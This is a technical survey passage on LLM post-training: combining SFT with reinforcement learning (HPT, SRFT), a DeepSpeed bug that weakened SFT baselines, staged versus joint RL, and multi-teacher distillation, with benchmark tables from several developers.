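$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HPT}} = w_{\text{RL}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + w_{\text{SFT}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad (w_{\text{RL}}, w_{\text{SFT}}) = \begin{cases}(1,0) & \text{if } P > c\\ (0,1) & \text{if } P \le c\end{cases}$$

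where c is a threshold. The weights could in principle vary smoothly with P, but in the experiments HPT simply switches between the two losses. With c = 0, the setting for the Qwen models, it trains on the example solution only when all eight attempts fail.

GRPO learns nothing from these questions. It gives each answer an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

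| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | What HPT trains on at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | The example solution |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | The model's own answers |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | The model's own answers |
| 8 | 0 | – | The model's own answers, with no effect |

Early in training the model fails many questions, so most updates are SFT. As it improves, most updates become reinforcement learning, and the share of SFT settles at a low level. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in the SFT phase longer than the 7-billion-parameter one. HPT is therefore a single run that still goes roughly from SFT to reinforcement learning, with each question switching to reinforcement learning when the model can solve it.

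More SFT didn't help. On the smaller model, the average over six mathematics tests was 41.9 at c = 0, 38.7 at c = 1/8 and 39.0 at c = 2/8.

Lv and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for combining the losses. They start from the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

where π_data is the source of the example solutions and μ sets how closely the model should follow them. Since π_data is fixed, reducing this KL divergence is the same as raising the probability of the examples, which is SFT. The gradient of the whole objective is then a reinforcement learning gradient plus μ times an SFT gradient.

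They conclude that the two can be trained together "without intrinsic conflict". The math doesn't prove this. Any two losses can be added into one objective, but their gradients may still push the same token in opposite directions, for instance if the example solution uses geometry and the model has had more success with algebra.

### SRFT's four terms

*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses SFT and reinforcement learning on every batch instead of switching between them. Its loss has four terms, two of which depend on the entropy of the model's predictions.

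| Training answers | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Example solutions | Ordinary SFT | 0.5 × e⁻ᴴ |
| Example solutions | Reinforcement learning, with the examples placed in the same group as the model's answers | 1 |
| The model's correct answers | Raises their probability | 0.1 × eᴴ |
| The model's wrong answers | Lowers their probability | 1 |

When the entropy H rises from 0.3 to 1, the weight on SFT falls from 0.37 to 0.18, and the weight on the model's correct answers rises from 0.13 to 0.27. The method treats high entropy as a sign that the examples are disturbing the model, so it reduces the SFT weight. Low entropy means that the model is settling on a few answers, so the loss reinforces them less. Fixing the SFT weight at 1 lowered the average mathematics score by 4.0 points, and fixing the weight on correct answers at 1 lowered it by 2.9.

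In reported tests, HPT and SRFT both clearly outperformed SFT followed by reinforcement learning. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, HPT scored 52.7 against 46.5 on six mathematics tests, and SRFT scored 59.5 against 54.5 on five.

### A bug in the baselines

Those wins now look doubtful. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the SFT models in several such comparisons (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*).

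The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, developers often split a batch into small parts and add up the gradients. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, only the first part's gradient reached it. With eight parts, the model would have learned from an eighth of its data. The other bug averaged the loss within each part before averaging across parts, so a token in a part with 100 tokens counted nine times as much as one in a part with 900.

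Fixing both raised the SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0, close to the 53.8 from a separate implementation. The merged methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered only the scores of the methods they were compared with. SRFT's baseline also used a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies, and retuning it added 5.5 points.

The next table compares the corrected pipeline with the merged methods. All of them used the same 46,000 problems, with solutions written by R1. Limozin and colleagues retrained ReLIFT themselves but took the SRFT and HPT scores from published papers.

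| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

In mathematics, corrected SFT alone on Qwen scored within about a point of the best merged method. Adding only 50 steps of reinforcement learning brought its score to 55.6, using less than half of ReLIFT's computation.

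The gap on Llama is very large, and the rewards during training suggest that the merged run had too few early successes for the model to learn from. In a merged run, the model has to learn to solve problems while also learning from its successes. Llama had seen much less mathematics in pretraining than Qwen's specialised model. After SFT, it earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of reinforcement learning, while ReLIFT, which started from the base model, never got above 30% in 500 steps.

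SRFT still did best outside mathematics, by 2.6 points, so merging may help somewhat with generalisation. The same bug probably affected HPT's experiments, but this isn't certain because the paper doesn't describe its SFT settings. Limozin and colleagues didn't test a merged loss that starts from a good SFT model, which might do better than either approach. Their experiments cover only mathematical training with models of seven and eight billion parameters.

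The problem could also affect MIFO, which alternates between the two kinds of training and followed the same SFT set-up as the affected studies. Any SFT baseline trained with the faulty DeepSpeed option after September 2024 may be too weak.

On Qwen, the order of the stages matters more than any of these differences. Fu and colleagues got an average score of 52.5 with the usual order, SFT and then reinforcement learning, and 49.4 with reinforcement learning alone. When they ran reinforcement learning first, the average fell to 37.4, because the later SFT on another model's solutions undid much of what reinforcement learning had achieved.

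### All domains at once, or one at a time?

Developers of large models rarely skip SFT now. They disagree more about how to organise the reinforcement learning that follows it.

For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek merged reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into one stage. Before that stage, the company trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, and used them to write SFT data for the general model. DeepSeek argued that a single reinforcement learning stage avoids the forgetting that comes with a sequence of stages.

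NVIDIA did the opposite in the same month. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a "cascade" that includes separate stages for instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps this approach. Yang and colleagues say that training on one domain rarely lowers scores in earlier ones, and sometimes raises them.

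They give two further reasons for separate stages. A developer can choose the settings for each domain, and the hardware spends less time waiting. In their code stage, answers could be 118,000 tokens long, and checking 2,048 programs took seven minutes on 384 processor cores. Checking whether an answer has fewer than 200 words is almost instant. If both tasks share a batch, the word-count task has to wait for the code task.

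Yet according to the same report, the cascade does "not fully eliminate capability drift". Training on checkable tasks often shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics. Training on instruction following made its answers less appealing to judges, so the team moved that stage to the start, where later RLHF could reverse the effect.

Cascade 2 also merges some stages. Science questions, tool use and structured output share one stage because the team saw no loss on any benchmark from training on them together, and their answers take similar time to write and check. Long-context training stayed separate because adding other domains to it hurt scores on unrelated benchmarks.

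The two developers' claims are compatible, because DeepSeek's is about sequences in general and NVIDIA's is about a sequence the team had ordered to limit interference. Reinforcement learning also tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. A model trained through a cascade of such stages could lose little at each one and still lose something noticeable after seven. A joint stage avoids that build-up, but only for the tasks in the mix, and those tasks can still interfere with one another.

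Neither claim rests on a direct comparison. Such a comparison would start from the same SFT checkpoint, use the same prompts and compute budget, and train in three ways: on all domains together, in a cascade in the chosen order, and in a cascade in random order. Without the random-order cascade, it's hard to know whether NVIDIA's result comes from using separate stages or from ordering them well.

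Safety is a more serious gap. Cascade 2 is trained on safety data in SFT and RLHF, then undergoes three more kinds of reinforcement learning, on long documents, code and software engineering. The team used a KL penalty in RLHF to protect other abilities, but not elsewhere. None of the later losses is designed to preserve refusals, and the main results don't test them. In Lu and colleagues' much smaller experiment, even reinforcement learning on arithmetic weakened refusals.

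### Distilling several specialists into one model

A third approach keeps the reinforcement learning separate and merges the results. The developer trains a specialist for each domain, then trains one student to match them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and a teacher supplies probabilities for every token in it. The loss at each position is

$$\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid s)}{\pi_T(v\mid s)}$$

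where s is the prompt and the answer so far, v runs over all possible next tokens, π is the student and π_T the teacher. This is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's tokens rather than the teacher's. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same form.

Suppose the student gives token A a probability of 70%, B 20% and C 10%, while the teacher gives A 20%, B 70% and C 10%. The divergence is 0.63. A method that needs less computation scores only the token the student wrote, giving −1.25 if it is A and +1.25 if it is B. These scores are right on average but vary a lot.

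*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the full sum for this reason, with more than ten teachers. DeepSeek found that the lower-compute estimate often made training unstable. Yang and colleagues used that estimate, but their distillation converged in 40 to 50 steps, though they had to raise the learning rate gradually at the start. Their run was smaller, with three teachers and a 30-billion-parameter model, which may be why the estimate worked.

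DeepSeek-V4 replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of V3.2 with distillation. According to DeepSeek, distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with averaging models' weights. The company had argued for merging the stages but moved away from merging within one generation, though it doesn't report how a mixed stage would have performed on the new model.

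Xiaomi (MiMo-V2-Flash) and NVIDIA (Nemotron 3 Ultra) also distil several teachers into one student. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, describes one of the newest recipes, which distils twelve specialists into one model. It sends each prompt to one teacher and uses the reverse KL as the entire loss.

Choosing a single teacher for each prompt matters because a student trained to match two teachers with equal weight does best when its probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of theirs. If a mathematics teacher puts 90% on one token and a writing teacher puts 90% on another, the student would be split evenly between the two tokens.

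### Teachers and reference models

A teacher in distillation is like a reference model in RLHF in that both are frozen and both enter the loss through a KL divergence measured on the trained model's answers. In RLHF, though, the KL term competes with a reward, penalizing the model for moving away from the reference to increase that reward. Distillation usually has no reward, so the best possible student is a copy of the teacher.

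The two are also linked mathematically. As the derivation of the RLHF optimum showed, maximising a reward under a KL penalty is the same as minimising the KL divergence from an ideal model, π\*. Nobody has π\*, so reinforcement learning has to approach it using rewards. A specialist that has finished reinforcement learning roughly approximates π\*, and it can give the student feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

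A teacher sometimes serves as a reference model. Cascade 2's mathematics teacher was the original SFT checkpoint, which was already strong at mathematics. On mathematics prompts, the distillation loss was therefore a KL penalty towards the SFT model, with no reward term to offset it.

An ordinary KL penalty applies only to the current stage's prompts, whereas multi-teacher distillation measures the divergence on prompts from every teacher's domain. Distillation does not protect a behaviour that has no teacher and no prompts, such as refusing harmful requests.

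Dense feedback also seems to make training faster. In Cascade 2, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's difficult prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF reached 80.7. Both methods scored about 71 on creative writing. But one of the teachers had already gone through RLHF, and the 52 steps don't include its training.

Distillation doesn't save memory, whereas removing a reference model saves the memory needed for one frozen copy. DeepSeek had to keep its teachers in shared storage and load them when needed. The teachers' full sets of probabilities were too large to store, since each covers over 100,000 tokens at every position, so the team saved each teacher's last internal state and recomputed the probabilities from it.

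Several developers use distillation to repair a staged pipeline instead of replacing it. Cascade 2 does this halfway through, with its own checkpoints as teachers. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 does it at the end, to recover abilities that later stages had weakened. The paper also describes a simpler variant from Microsoft, in which MAI-Thinking-1 is trained with SFT on filtered answers from its specialists, followed by a light round of reinforcement learning on safety, unnecessary refusals and style, with some science and coding problems mixed in to protect its reasoning.

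| Model | Reinforcement learning | How the abilities come together |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning first, then reasoning and preferences | SFT data, then a mixed final stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Separate specialists, then all domains together | SFT data, then a mixed final stage |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Mostly one domain at a time | Distillation from earlier checkpoints, midway |
| GLM-5 | In stages | Distillation at the end |
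| DeepSeek-V4 | Separate specialists | Distillation from over ten teachers |
| Solar Open 2 | Separate specialists | Distillation from twelve teachers |

Almost all of these developers now train abilities separately at some point and combine them later. This may be partly for convenience, since separate teams can work on separate specialist models.

### Controlled tests

Developers' reports seldom compare alternatives under equal conditions. Wang and colleagues tried to do so with Qwen3-8B-Base in a study published in September 2026. They trained the model in four successive stages, on mathematics, web search, online customer service and instruction following. The web search and customer service stages began with some SFT to teach the model to use tools. The team then tried several ways to repair the final model.

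The table shows one test for each stage. AIME 2026 is for mathematics, NQ for search, τ³-Retail for customer service and IF-Eval for instructions.

| Model | AIME 2026 | NQ | τ³-Retail | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
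| After instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Final model, then distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Final model, then SFT on specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of the four checkpoints' weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

Training on search barely affected the model's mathematics performance, but training on customer service erased nearly all its gains in both. Training on instructions then brought the search score back from 14.6 to 33.5 without any search questions, so part of the skill must have survived in the weights. The study found far more forgetting than NVIDIA reports. Its smaller model, use of SFT within the stages and less careful ordering could all contribute, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

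Distillation recovered most of the lost mathematical ability and all of the lost search ability, with little harm to the other two abilities. SFT on specialists' answers raised both slightly more, but it undid most of the instruction training and changed the weights much more. As in the earlier comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning, learning from the model's own answers did less damage.

However, using reverse KL alone caused a collapse on search tasks. When several search queries would work equally well, the student settled on one and lost the others. The team fixed this by adding a forward KL term wherever the teacher was uncertain. This term averages over the teacher's tokens. Solar Open 2's developers report stable training with reverse KL alone, so the problem may depend on the task or the model.

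Wang and colleagues got their best overall results with their own method, which keeps the abilities partly separate. It gives each domain a small set of added weights and sends each task to the set for its domain. The method matched distillation on mathematics and did better on search and customer service, where it scored 49.7 and 32.9.

The result for averaged weights comes from one version of the technique and may not hold for others. Wang and colleagues averaged four successive checkpoints of one model, counting each equally, although the earlier checkpoints had not been trained on the later tasks. The developers of Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking (2025) instead trained separate experts in science, code and agent tasks in parallel and then combined their weights, after seeing domains interfere with one another in mixed runs.

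Their study also has no run that trains on all four domains together, so it measures how much training in stages hurts performance and how much the repairs help, but not whether merging would have avoided the problem. PilotRL (2025), a method for training agents that plan ahead, comes closer to that test. Its model first learns to follow plans, then to write better ones, and finally to do both together. Merging the three stages lowered performance. But these stages were designed to build on one another, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of a curriculum than about mixing unrelated domains.
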